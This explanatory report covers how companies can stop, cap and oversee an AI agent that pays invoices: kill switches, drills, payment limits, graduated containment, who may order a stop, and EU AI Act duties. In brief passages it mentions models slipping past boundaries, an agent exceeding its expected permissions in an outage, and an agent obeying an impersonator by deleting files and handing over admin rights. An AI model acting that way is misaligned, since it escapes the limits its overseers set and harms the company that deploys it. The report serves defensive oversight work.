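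She first closes the queue so that the host program accepts no new invoices. Supplier emails still arrive in the mailbox, where they do no harm. At almost the same time, a colleague suspends the bank key, cancels any tokens the bank lets him cancel, and disables the agent's account in the accounting system.

The host program may have started other programs, and in this case it has started a retry job, which resends payments that the bank has not acknowledged. A scheduled job also sends a batch at 18:00 each day, and a supervisor program restarts the host program whenever it crashes. If the analyst ends the host program first, the supervisor may restart it within seconds, so she disables the supervisor and the schedule before she ends anything.

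Ending a program erases its memory, which might include the altered bank details or an attacker's instructions. The key no longer works, and the analyst has checked with the bank that no token does either, so she can take a few minutes to copy the memory before she ends the programs. If payments were still going out, she would end the programs first and accept the loss of evidence. She also locks the traces against deletion and saves the current versions of the agent's instructions and settings.

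Finance meanwhile asks the bank for every payment since 13:00. The bank lists 40, of which 29 are complete, 8 are pending and 3 are scheduled for Friday. Those last three would have gone out even though the agent had stopped on Tuesday, because they were already in the bank's system. Finance cancels the 11 that have not gone through. It compares the other 29 with the traces and asks the bank to recover any that went to a changed account. Where the bank's list and the company's records differ, finance marks the invoice as uncertain so that nobody pays it again.

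The company then switches to its fallback, the manual process that keeps work going during a halt. Clerks use the bank's website to pay urgent invoices only. They need their own logins, because the agent's key no longer works, and a list of bank details from before 13:00, because the current list may be wrong. A fallback that depends on the same credentials or records as the agent would fail along with it.

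Restarting an agent is a separate decision from stopping it. In machine safety, resetting an emergency stop button must not start the machine; somebody has to give a second command. The same rule suits an agent. Gulf News warns that restarting before staff have checked unfinished transactions and scheduled work could let the problem continue, and advises companies to agree beforehand who approves a restart. In this example, the head of finance would want to know how the bank details changed and whether someone has corrected them. The agent should then receive new credentials, since an attacker may have copied the old ones.

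### Kill functions in trading

Financial firms have operated fast automated systems for decades, and regulators have written rules for stopping them. The EU's standards for algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, require an investment firm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader or desk sent each order, because otherwise it could not cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest.

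The function covers unexecuted orders only, so the firm has to deal with completed trades by other means.

In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 focuses on controls that act before an order reaches the market. Brokers must have systems reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders above set credit or capital thresholds. They must review those controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year.

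Knight Capital, an American broker, was subject to that rule on 1 August 2012, when a software fault cost it more than $460 million. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against Knight. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The software was an automated order router called SMARS, which ran on eight servers. It split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market.

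In late July technicians installed new code on the servers, but one of them missed the eighth server, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the work. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg could also no longer stop itself, because in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares bought or sold and had never retested the old function.

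The first signs came before trading opened. From about 8:01, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails, each mentioning SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending new orders for trades that were already complete. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

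As trading opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building in one of the firm's accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not show limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind because of the volume of trades. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the positions were coming from.

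The technology team searched for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market. To try to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made matters worse because those servers still held Power Peg, and incoming orders now activated it there too.

The loss averaged more than $10 million for each minute that the orders flowed, although the final sum depended on the prices at which Knight later sold the shares. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement and said the case was the first enforcement action under the rule.

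The failed repair is the best evidence from the Knight case for stopping a system before diagnosing it. The team changed a live system that it did not yet understand. If the team had disconnected SMARS first, the same mistake would have cost nothing until somebody reconnected the system. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to halt SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups had a shutdown for certain strategies that exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

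The case also supports safeguards other than an off switch. Most of the SEC's criticism concerns missing limits and unchecked software, and the SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the event. Someone who read and understood the emails could also have averted it. Disconnecting the system quickly would have reduced the loss, perhaps to a tenth if done within five minutes, but would not have prevented the fault.

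### What a drill should measure

In its first assessment under the rule, Knight largely listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. The chief executive then certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error he had not noticed. Telling a board that "we have a kill switch" has the same weakness, because it confirms that a control exists without showing whether it would work.

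A drill provides better evidence if it measures the effect of a stop where the harm would occur, which for the payments agent is at the bank. The company could let the agent send very small payments to a company-owned account at the normal rate of 40 an hour, and plant a false alert.

| Time | Event | Payments since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The alert appears | 0 |
| 09:06 | The duty analyst opens it | 4 |
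| 09:14 | The deputy head of finance orders a stop | 9 |
| 09:15 | The analyst ends the host program and suspends the bank key | 10 |
| 09:31 | The retry job makes a last payment with an earlier token | 12 |
| 09:40 | The analyst confirms from the bank's list that payments have ceased | 12 |

A team that watched only the host program would have recorded a successful stop at 09:15. The bank's list shows two later payments, which exposed a retry job that somebody had left out of the instructions. At the normal average of $2,500, the 12 payments would have been worth $30,000.

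People took 14 of the first 15 minutes in the drill, so a faster switch would have saved very little. The company could shorten the decision by making stopping the default. According to Gulf News, OpenAI says that after its most severe monitoring alerts it should pause the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Thirty minutes is probably too long for an agent that can move $100,000 an hour, but the company could apply the same rule with a five-minute limit.

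The drill should continue after the system has stopped. The company can time how long finance needs to account for every payment, check that investigators can read the preserved evidence, and see whether clerks can pay an urgent invoice using the fallback. It should also record what else stopped, because staff might hesitate to use the switch in a real emergency if it halts unrelated work.

A drill held on a weekday morning, with the agent's programmers in the room, is weak evidence that the company could stop the agent on a Sunday night. Some drills should take place without warning, with deputies in charge, or with the company's usual login system unavailable. Administrators often need that login system to reach the control that suspends credentials, and a drill without it can reveal this dependence.

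### Whether a switch gives false comfort

Sceptics argue that an off switch can leave a company worse off, because managers who trust it may give an agent more power than they otherwise would and then find that the switch fails. Gulf News describes a milder form of the problem, in which a quiet dashboard makes an incident look finished while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

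This is a good argument against an untested switch, and supporters of the switch accept it; that is why they ask for a tested one. But drills can also give false comfort, especially when there are few of them. If a stop fails with probability *p* each time, independently, the chance that *n* drills all succeed is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

Four successful quarterly drills are weak evidence that an off switch is reliable, because a switch that fails 53% of the time would still pass all four about one time in twenty. To rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, a company would need 59 successes without a failure. Halting payments that many times is impractical, but the company could automate the simplest part of the drill by having a program create and suspend a test key every night.

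Full drills are more useful for finding specific faults, such as the forgotten retry job, so each drill should differ from the last. The company should also repeat the relevant part of the drill after any change to the agent's tools or credentials, because a new tool may have its own key that nobody has added to the shutdown instructions.

Testing can itself cause harm. In October 2011, ten months before the SMARS failure, Knight ran a weekend disaster recovery test with artificial data. One of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It responded with narrow fixes, including a new item on its checklist for such tests, but did not consider whether its controls would stop erroneous orders from other systems. A company that tests its payments agent should confirm afterwards that the test account, the false alert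 and any temporary permissions have been removed.

Drills on a copy of the system avoid most of that danger, but the copy may lack the retry job, the supervisor program or the bank's real token lifetime. A sensible compromise is to rehearse the sequence on a copy and then run a shorter live test at a quiet time.

Even a well-rehearsed team needs minutes to notice a fault and decide what to do, while the agent can complete a wrong payment in eight seconds. Only a limit already in place can prevent that first payment, however fast the switch is.

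## The case for limits set in advance

A company that relies only on stopping its payments agent accepts that some bad payments will go out first. It could also decide in advance what the agent will never be able to do, and keep the emergency stop for problems those limits don't prevent.

Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, AWS, argued for setting limits in advance in an essay of 23 November 2026. Bensinger (2026), in *Amazon’s AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI*, reports his principle that engineers should control the outcomes of systems "regardless of what's running inside them". Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’* reports that he likens the kill switch to a car's emergency brake, a last resort for drivers who rely on the ordinary brakes and steering. TechRadar's *Get the foundation right* (2026) gives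 two reasons he does not rely on a model's good behaviour. A model pursuing an objective will go through any gap in its boundaries, just as water gets through any crack in a basement's foundation without intending to. Models also change so often that their current behaviour may not last more than a few months.

Speed is another reason to set limits in advance. AWS warns that an agent can complete an unintended action before a person can intervene, and that it may miss an unstated rule that would make a human hesitate. It tells customers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow. This is probably the strongest argument for limits, because a company can list and test an agent's permissions, while nobody can reliably predict what a model will do with an unfamiliar invoice.

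Garman has a commercial interest in this argument. He published the essay days before AWS's annual conference, where the company put governance and security at the centre of its plans for agents (Kelly, 2026, *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines*).

Banks have less commercial interest in promoting AI controls. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) describes how several large and mid-sized American banks responded to the breach of Hugging Face in July. They are separating their own agents from critical systems, restricting the agents' credentials, limiting how long they can work, and blocking their access to passwords and records. The account comes from unnamed sources, and some of the measures were mentioned by only one of them. No bank had suffered such an incident. The report is therefore evidence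 of where cautious companies are putting their effort, but not of how well the measures work.

### What a cap does to the loss

If a team takes 30 minutes to detect a fault in the payments agent, 20 to decide what to do and 10 to make the stop take effect, the loss is

40 × $2,500 × (30 + 20 + 10) / 60 = $100,000.

If the agent also holds a token that the bank will accept for another hour, the payments continue for two hours and the loss doubles to $200,000.

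Now suppose the bank refuses any payment that would take the agent's total for the day above $20,000. The agent reaches this cap after eight average payments, or 12 minutes. For one day,

loss = the smaller of $100,000 × *T* and $20,000,

where *T* is the total response time in hours. A team that can stop the agent within 12 minutes will do better than the cap. A slower team will lose $20,000 that day whether it takes half an hour or until midnight, and the leftover token makes no difference.

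The cap limits losses to $20,000 a day, so a fault that begins on Friday and goes unnoticed until Sunday night could cost $60,000. If the cap resets at midnight, $20,000 could also go out just before midnight and another $20,000 just after. Applying the cap to the previous 24 hours prevents this. The bank must also add each payment to the total before releasing it, since two requests that arrive together could otherwise both be approved when the cap has room for only one.

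### Where each limit has to sit

Limits must be outside the agent's control. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports that Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute advise companies to apply the user's permissions when an agent fetches data, and to filter the results before they reach the model. The model then cannot be persuaded to disclose a record it never received.

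For the same reason, a payment limit is better placed at the bank, or at a gateway that holds the bank key, than in the host program. An attacker who took over the host program could remove a limit stored there. Even without an attacker, a retry job might send payments without counting them toward the limit.

Least privilege means giving a system only the access its task requires. Garman would give an agent no more permissions than the person operating it has, and often far fewer. For example, the head of finance can add suppliers and change their bank details, but the payments agent needs to do neither. If the agent's account in the accounting system lacks those rights, the agent cannot add a fake supplier and then pay it.

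The company can also limit what a short-lived credential is used for. It could issue a separate one for each invoice, valid for five minutes and a single payment, and the bank or gateway would refuse any other use. The gateway can also wait until it has approved a request before adding the bank key, so neither the model nor the host program ever holds the key. This is one way to keep passwords out of an agent's reach, as the banks are trying to do.

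The operating system or cloud platform has to enforce an agent's isolated environment, or sandbox. Isolation is useful both before and after launch. Deoras of AWS told Fortune (2026) that agents need somewhere to fail safely before they touch live systems, because without it they will either be too cautious or take serious risks. The payments agent could work through last month's invoices on a copy of the accounts, with a bank key that can't move money. Someone should check that the copy is isolated, since a misconfigured test environment can have a live internet connection.

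Denying network access by default means refusing every connection the company has not listed. The payments agent needs to reach the model's supplier, the accounting system, the invoice mailbox, the log store and the payment gateway. A firewall outside the agent's machine should block everything else. A listed connection can still carry harmful traffic. For example, an agent that can send email from the invoice mailbox could send a confidential file to any address, so it should have permission only to read the mailbox.

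Caps can apply to the number of actions, their value, or the time an agent may run. They work best together, because a limit of $10,000 on each payment does not prevent five payments of $9,900. The bank or gateway should enforce the caps on number and value, and the software that starts the agent should enforce the time limit. An invoice normally takes eight seconds, so that software could end any task still running after a minute. According to Hindustan Times, the banks are also capping how much work an agent may do, which limits its cost and the damage from a fault.

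Human approval is best reserved for actions that are hard to reverse, such as a payment to an account whose details have just changed. Suppose one payment in 200 goes to an account that changed in the past month. If the agent runs continuously, it makes 960 payments a day, so a clerk would have about five to check and enough time to phone each supplier on a number recorded before the change. The gateway should hold each of these payments until a separate approval system confirms the clerk's decision, and the clerk should see the account details from the supplier records, not the agent's summary of them.

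An automatic circuit breaker cuts off access when a measurement crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person. A cap blocks only the excess, but a breaker blocks all access until someone resets it. The breaker belongs in the gateway, which handles every payment request.

What a breaker measures matters more than how fast it works. If invoices arrive at random and average 40 an hour, a breaker that trips above 50 an hour would interrupt normal work about once a day. Raising the threshold to 60 would reduce false alarms to about one every five weeks, but neither setting would catch an agent that pays fraudsters at its usual rate. A breaker that trips on the third request in an hour to pay a recently changed account would also raise a false alarm about every five weeks. If every invoice had fraudulent bank details, this breaker would trip within about five minutes. For payments of average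 size, the loss would be no more than $7,500, even if the clerk had approved all three requests.

### Reducing an agent's powers in steps

Some security practitioners object to the kill switch because it can only leave a system fully on or turn it off. Olivier (2026), in *It's a dimmer switch, not a kill switch*, credits the dimmer comparison to Jonathan Chan, a former security executive at the healthcare company Episource. Stopping an agent that handles patient referrals leaves the referrals in a queue, which may be a second incident. Olivier would first remove the agent's access to the most sensitive systems, make it read-only where possible, and require approval for actions above a certain value. The company would then restore access if the agent proves sound, or keep reducing it until almost nothing remains. Olivier writes for Cerbos, which sells software for controlling permissions in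 this way.

This approach, graduated containment, works only if the company has decided on the steps beforehand, because few people can design sensible permissions during an incident. A plan for the payments agent might look like this.

| Level | What the agent can still do | Trigger | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Closer monitoring | Everything, while staff read a sample of traces each hour | A new model version, or twice the usual number of refused actions | A week without further warning signs |
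| 2. Lower caps | Pay up to $1,000 at a time, ten times an hour | More than 60 payment requests in an hour | Staff explain the surge, then raise the caps over three days |
| 3. Approval of every payment | Prepare payments for a person to release | One confirmed wrong payment | Staff fix the cause, and the agent handles 200 past invoices correctly |
| 4. Read-only | Read invoices and match them to orders | A second wrong payment, or a third request in an hour to pay a recently changed account | Finance verifies the bank details, and the agent returns to level 3 |
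| 5. Isolation | Nothing outside its own machine | Signs of an intruder, or an attempt to alter a log or a limit | The company rebuilds the agent from a clean copy and issues new credentials |
| 6. Full shutdown | Nothing | Isolation fails, or investigators have copied the evidence they need | The restart procedure that follows any full stop |

The thresholds are illustrative, and a company would have to set its own from its normal traffic. The agent need not pass through every level. If there are signs of an intruder, it should go straight to level 5, because every intermediate step gives the intruder more time. Olivier similarly distinguishes an agent that is "drifting", meaning it has departed from its authorised plan, from one that an attacker has compromised.

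Software can move the agent to a stricter level without waiting for anyone, since restricting it by mistake usually causes only a delay. A person should decide when to restore its powers. Otherwise an intruder could keep the agent quiet until the software restored its access.

The middle levels also have drawbacks. At level 2, a faulty agent can still lose $10,000 an hour. At level 3, a clerk has to approve a payment every 90 seconds, which is tolerable for an afternoon but probably not for a week. Removing a tool halfway through an invoice can leave work unfinished, as an abrupt stop can, so the new limits should normally take effect after the current invoice is finished, unless an attacker is involved.

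A company can use the same scale to introduce an agent gradually. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* proposes that agents gain permissions through sustained reliability and lose them when their performance declines. The payments agent might start at level 3 and, if it proves reliable, be allowed to pay without approval. But a good record on routine invoices is weak evidence of how it will handle rare ones, so the cap should stay in place after the approvals end.

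### When every action is within the limits

An agent can do great harm without exceeding a limit. If it loses $20,000 a day and nobody notices for 30 days, the company loses $600,000. An agent that may look up one supplier's details at a time can also eventually copy the whole list. Olivier points out that identity checks block agents without valid access but do nothing about one that has access and starts using it in unexpected ways.

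Companies can respond by limiting totals as well as single actions. The gateway could apply a monthly cap to each supplier and refuse any payment that takes the total above the purchase order. It could also limit how many suppliers' details the agent may read in a day. These rules catch more, but somebody has to think of each one in advance. A company with good limits still needs the traces and the bank's statement to detect a slow loss through ordinary-looking payments. The cap gives people more time to find the loss if somebody is checking those records.

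### When approval becomes a habit

Requiring a person to approve every action is less safe than it sounds because people stop reading the requests. *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, from Understanding AI, describes its author's test of Claude Code, which asked permission before it ran potentially harmful commands. He often did not understand the requests, grew tired of them, and gave blanket permission for many common commands.

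Eric Brandwine of Amazon describes a similar process in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, in which people take shortcuts, nothing terrible follows, and the shortcuts become normal. His example is a nurse who responds to every alarm on her first day in an emergency room, but no longer does after weeks of false ones. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is consistent with the unread error emails at Knight Capital.

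Swami Sivasubramanian, the AWS vice president for agents, wants people to set the boundaries and take responsibility for the results instead of approving each step. PTI's *AI agents will transform work, but safety must be engineered in* reports that he said this while promoting Greenlight, a new AWS service that uses automated reasoning to keep agents within their rules, and that he claimed mathematical certainty for the approach. The software's proofs can cover only the rules and data it is given. If a fraudster has altered the supplier list, the software could correctly prove that a payment went to a listed account even though the money was stolen.

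It is better to ask for fewer approvals, because a clerk can investigate five payments a day but not 960. The company could also plant an occasional false request and record whether the clerk rejects it. The clerk will still sometimes be wrong, so the cap should apply to approved payments too.

### When the limits remove the benefit

A cap of $20,000 a day on all payments would make the agent almost useless. It normally pays $2.4 million a day, so the cap would allow less than 1% of its work and leave the rest to people. AWS describes the same dilemma, in which full access is risky because agents fail unpredictably, but read-only access leaves most of an agent's value unused.

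A company can keep most of the benefit by placing the tightest cap where the danger is greatest. If one payment in 200 goes to a recently changed account, those payments average about $12,000 a day. A daily cap of $20,000 on them would rarely interfere, and it would limit the day's loss from altered bank details to that amount. For long-established accounts, the gateway could allow normal volumes but block any payment larger than the order. Money sent to these accounts by mistake goes to firms the company already knows, which will usually return it or issue a credit. Some risk would remain from a dishonest supplier or from an account that a fraudster changed before the 30 days began.

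It is harder to say whether companies will keep such limits under competitive pressure. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and their co-authors warned in 2024 that organisations might have to cut back on expensive human checks or lose to rivals that did. Understanding AI calls this a failure of imagination, because people have always delegated work to others who might abuse their trust, and have found affordable ways to supervise them. The payments example supports Understanding AI's argument, since a cap costs almost nothing once it is in place. The warning is stronger for broader jobs, such as writing and installing software, where an agent needs wide access to be useful and every restriction will seem to its employer like a delay.

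### When somebody sets the limits wrongly

In February 2026 the Financial Times linked a December 2025 outage at AWS to Kiro, Amazon's programming agent. According to LeadDev, Amazon replied that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts and that the agent had broader permissions than engineers expected. In a statement quoted by Docker, Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, adds that Kiro had a human operator's permissions in a system where the real safeguard had been a colleague asking whether the operator was sure.

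If Amazon's account is right, the limits mattered, but one of the world's most experienced operators of access controls got them wrong. A manufacturer should expect to make similar mistakes. The ThoughtSpot executive who wrote in TechRadar interprets two of the year's incidents at AI developers the same way. He blames configuration, network monitoring and boundaries in systems that nobody had fully mapped, and thinks an emergency shutdown power would not have prevented either incident.

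Garman proposes stress-testing the controls and monitoring models continuously. Every night, a program could use the payments agent's own account to request a payment of $10,001, a payment to an unlisted supplier, a change of bank details and a connection to an outside website. The company's systems should refuse all four. If any request succeeds, the program raises an alert and the agent moves to level 4 until someone corrects the setting. The payment requests should name accounts that the company owns, in case a limit fails.

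Such tests are easier to repeat than a drill of the off switch because they do not interrupt work. A company testing nightly would reach 59 successes, too many to expect from live drills, in about two months. The tests are not fully independent, though, because a wrong setting stays wrong until someone changes it. They also don't cover permissions that nobody thought to test, such as Kiro's extra permissions.

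### What the switch still adds

Much of the disagreement over the kill switch is about what the term means. The ThoughtSpot executive declares the kill switch dead but wants companies to be able to revoke one agent's credentials without shutting down everything else, which is a kill switch in the broad sense. Olivier's dimmer can reduce access to almost zero, and Garman keeps the emergency brake. The banks are reviewing kill switches while tightening permissions, and want the switches to identify any other processes the agent started.

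The two camps still differ over what to build first. Limits cover only the harm that somebody foresaw and wrote into a rule, whereas a stop can work against a fault that nobody understands. But a stop comes after the harm has begun, which is sometimes too late. A single email can disclose a confidential file before anyone can halt the agent, and a cap on the number of emails wouldn't prevent it either, so the agent should not have access to the file.

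Limits therefore work best for a narrow task whose harm a company can measure, such as paying invoices. For that task, a manufacturer would do well to cap payments before it spends money on a faster off switch. The case for limits is weaker for an agent with varied work and wide access, because nobody can list everything it should not do. The company will then depend more on noticing trouble and stopping the agent.

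Even for the payments agent, a breaker can take only the first step. It can switch the agent to read-only within seconds, but $100,000 of invoices will then go unpaid every hour, and some may be owed to a supplier whose parts keep the factory running. A person has to decide whether to restore the agent's access or shut it down completely.

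## The case for settling who may order a stop

Deciding whether to stop the payments agent can take longer than stopping it. In the off-switch drill, eight minutes passed between the duty analyst opening the alert and the deputy head of finance ordering a stop. Five payments went out in that time, and some of them might have been held back if the analyst had been allowed to act alone.

People who would settle authority first argue that such delays matter as much as the equipment. Perez makes the fullest case in the second version of *The Law of Stop* (4 October 2026), where he describes a means of interruption as "not simply a technical artifact, a red button, but an institutional practice". An analyst who can suspend the bank key may still hesitate if she does not know whether she is allowed to, or what will happen to her if she is wrong.

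### Four questions about any stop

Perez examines every stop with the same four questions:

- What can people interrupt, how quickly, and what damage might the stop itself do?
- Who may interrupt it, and against whose objection?
- What evidence is enough to justify a stop?
- Whose knowledge counts when people decide whether that evidence exists?

A company can agree on what evidence justifies stopping an AI system and still ignore the people who have that evidence. It might decide that one payment to a fraudster is enough, then disregard a report of such a payment because it came from a junior clerk.

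Suppose a supplier phones to say that somebody has changed its bank details without permission. The clerk who takes the call knows most about the fault but cannot reach the payment gateway. The duty analyst can suspend the bank key but doesn't know about the call. The head of finance has the authority to order a stop, but she is on a flight, and her department's costs rise whenever the agent is off. Perez treats this separation of knowledge, capacity, authority and incentive as the central difficulty in stopping agents. He writes mainly about separate companies, such as a developer and a deployer, but the same problem can arise within one finance department.

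### From the escalator to the agent

The answers to the four questions depend on the machine. Perez compares three older kinds of stop with the stopping of AI agents.

| Kind of stop | What people can interrupt | Who may do it | On what evidence | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | The whole machine, at once and usually safely | Anyone present | A danger that anyone can see | Any bystander's |
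| Process plant | The process, in a set order, because an abrupt halt can cause a release | Qualified operators; regulators and courts | Thresholds set in advance | Certified experts' and officials' |
| Railway | One train, with effects on the trains around it | Passengers can raise an alarm; drivers and controllers respond | Signals defined in rule books | Passengers' and staff's |
| Agentic AI | Parts of the system, while others may keep running | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for its own part | Largely the regulated company's own judgement | Divided, with no settled way to combine it |

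Even an escalator's stop button only helps if someone presses it. In February 2026 an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents prove little, and news of the death may have helped as much as the campaign, but the button was available both times.

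At a process plant, the person who first notices a leak may not know how to shut the plant down safely. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge order one. A company could divide authority to stop an AI agent in much the same way.

The railways also needed rules for what a driver should do when no signal came. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, the guard of a stalled train laid small explosive charges on the rail behind it. The driver of the next train had to stop when he heard one explode, and if no further signal followed, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal.

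On a modern train, the passenger alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it alerts the driver, who chooses where to stop. This works badly if nobody answers the passengers. When smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm but saw little or no response, and about thirteen climbed out onto the track. Similarly, a clerk who reports a bad payment and hears nothing might start changing supplier records herself.

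An agent may work around an attempt to stop it, or it may obey a stop command from the wrong person. Perez recounts a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent then followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. A company should therefore send stop commands through a control that sits outside the agent and checks who is asking.

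### What was missing in 1,213 incidents

Perez also tested his argument on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. He used 80 incidents to develop his questions, fixed the questions, and then had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently classify the other 1,400. After reviewing the models' disagreements in 200 incidents, he fixed the rules for settling them and then applied those rules to the whole set.

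The study excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213. In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. People or institutions stopped it in most of the other 241. Companies withdrew 76 systems, agencies or executives halted 58, courts halted 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34. Automatic technical stops accounted for the remaining 32.

For each incident without a stop, the coding also recorded whether one had been possible. In 340 cases a stop was available and nobody used it. In the other 632, there was either no legal or institutional authority to require a stop (506 cases) or no technology to carry one out (126). The split between these two causes varied greatly with the harm and the system. The table counts each of the 632 incidents twice, once by harm and once by system.

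| Harm or system | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share lacking authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic system | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System assisting a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic system | 5 | 30 | 14% |

A faulty payments agent would cause economic harm, and in incidents of that kind the authority to order a stop was usually missing. But it is also an agentic system, and incidents involving those usually lacked the technology to carry out a stop. The agentic row is too small to show which problem a payments agent would be more likely to have. It contains 35 incidents, and 23 of the 30 that lacked the technology involved vehicles or robots. Only six involved software agents.

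"Authority" in this study also differs from an analyst's permission to act. In many of the 506 cases, nobody had the legal power to make a platform remove a deepfake or to make an agency give up a biased scoring tool, whereas a manufacturer already has the legal right to halt its own agent. The 340 unused stops are therefore more relevant to a company, because somebody could have acted and did not. That number is also uncertain, because the two models' labels differed in 273 of the 972 cases on whether a stop was available or merely possible, and Perez counted those cases as available unless another rule applied.

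The share lacking authority depends heavily on one coding rule. The study classified harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms as a gap in the law, although it also recorded that reliable screening of such content is not technically feasible. This rule appears in both models' reasons for 249 of the 506 legal cases. On the extreme assumption that all 249 were technical gaps instead, the share lacking authority would fall from 80% to 41%. The breakdown by harm and system was also exploratory and not among the hypotheses Perez had registered.

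The 80% figure is more robust, since it barely changes when the analysis is limited to incidents on which both models fully agreed. But it describes reported incidents, not AI systems in general. A stop that quietly prevents harm rarely reaches the database, and withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. The models can also agree on the wrong coding. Perez checked 24 cases on which they agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult or serious, and changed the coding in five.

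The study is therefore good evidence that people with authority stop more AI systems than automatic switches do. But it only weakly supports spending a company's first month on settling who may order a stop instead of on equipment, particularly if the company runs agents.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that supplies the system, to give the people overseeing it a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

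Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules.

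None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* records. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, they will apply from 2 August 2028. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, gives the same two dates in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

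The payments agent is probably not high-risk, because paying suppliers is not one of the listed uses. An agent that screened the manufacturer's job applicants probably would be. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The European Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

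Even for high-risk systems, the Act leaves open most of what a company needs to decide. It does not define a safe state. It requires overseers to have authority, but does not specify who may order a halt or what evidence that person needs. Perez points out that it sets the order in which companies must inform one another, but not the order in which they must act, and that nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. The deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two to fifteen days, far too long for controlling a running agent.

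Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and corporate frameworks and found binding stop requirements in seven. Only three, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system in operation. None of the forty specifies who may authorise returning a stopped system to service.

### A one-page delegation for the payments agent

A company can answer these questions on one page. The manufacturer's page covers three levels of stop. A pause makes the agent read-only. A full stop ends the host program and suspends all the agent's credentials. Closing the account with the model's supplier is the most drastic because it also halts other systems.

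| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who may pause the agent alone? | Any accounts clerk, the treasurer or the duty analyst |
| Who may stop the whole payments service? | The duty analyst, the head of finance or her deputy, each acting alone |
| Who may close the supplier account? | The CISO or a named deputy |
| What evidence suffices by day? | For a pause, an honest concern in one sentence. For a full stop, a confirmed wrong payment, signs of an intruder, or payments that continue after a pause |
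| What evidence suffices at night? | For a pause, the same as by day. For a full stop, any one of these: a payment on the bank's list with no trace; a supplier's or the bank's report of altered details; an alert that the analyst cannot explain within five minutes |
| What if nobody answers the phone? | The pause stays in force, and the analyst may order a full stop |
| Who must hear about it? | At once, the duty analyst and the finance manager on call. Within an hour, the head of finance, the treasurer and the CISO. By the next morning, internal audit and the person who raised the concern |
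| Who may restart it? | After a pause, the head of finance or her deputy. After a full stop, the head of finance with the CISO's written agreement |
| What protects the person who stopped it? | No penalty for a stop made honestly for a stated reason, even if the reason proves wrong |

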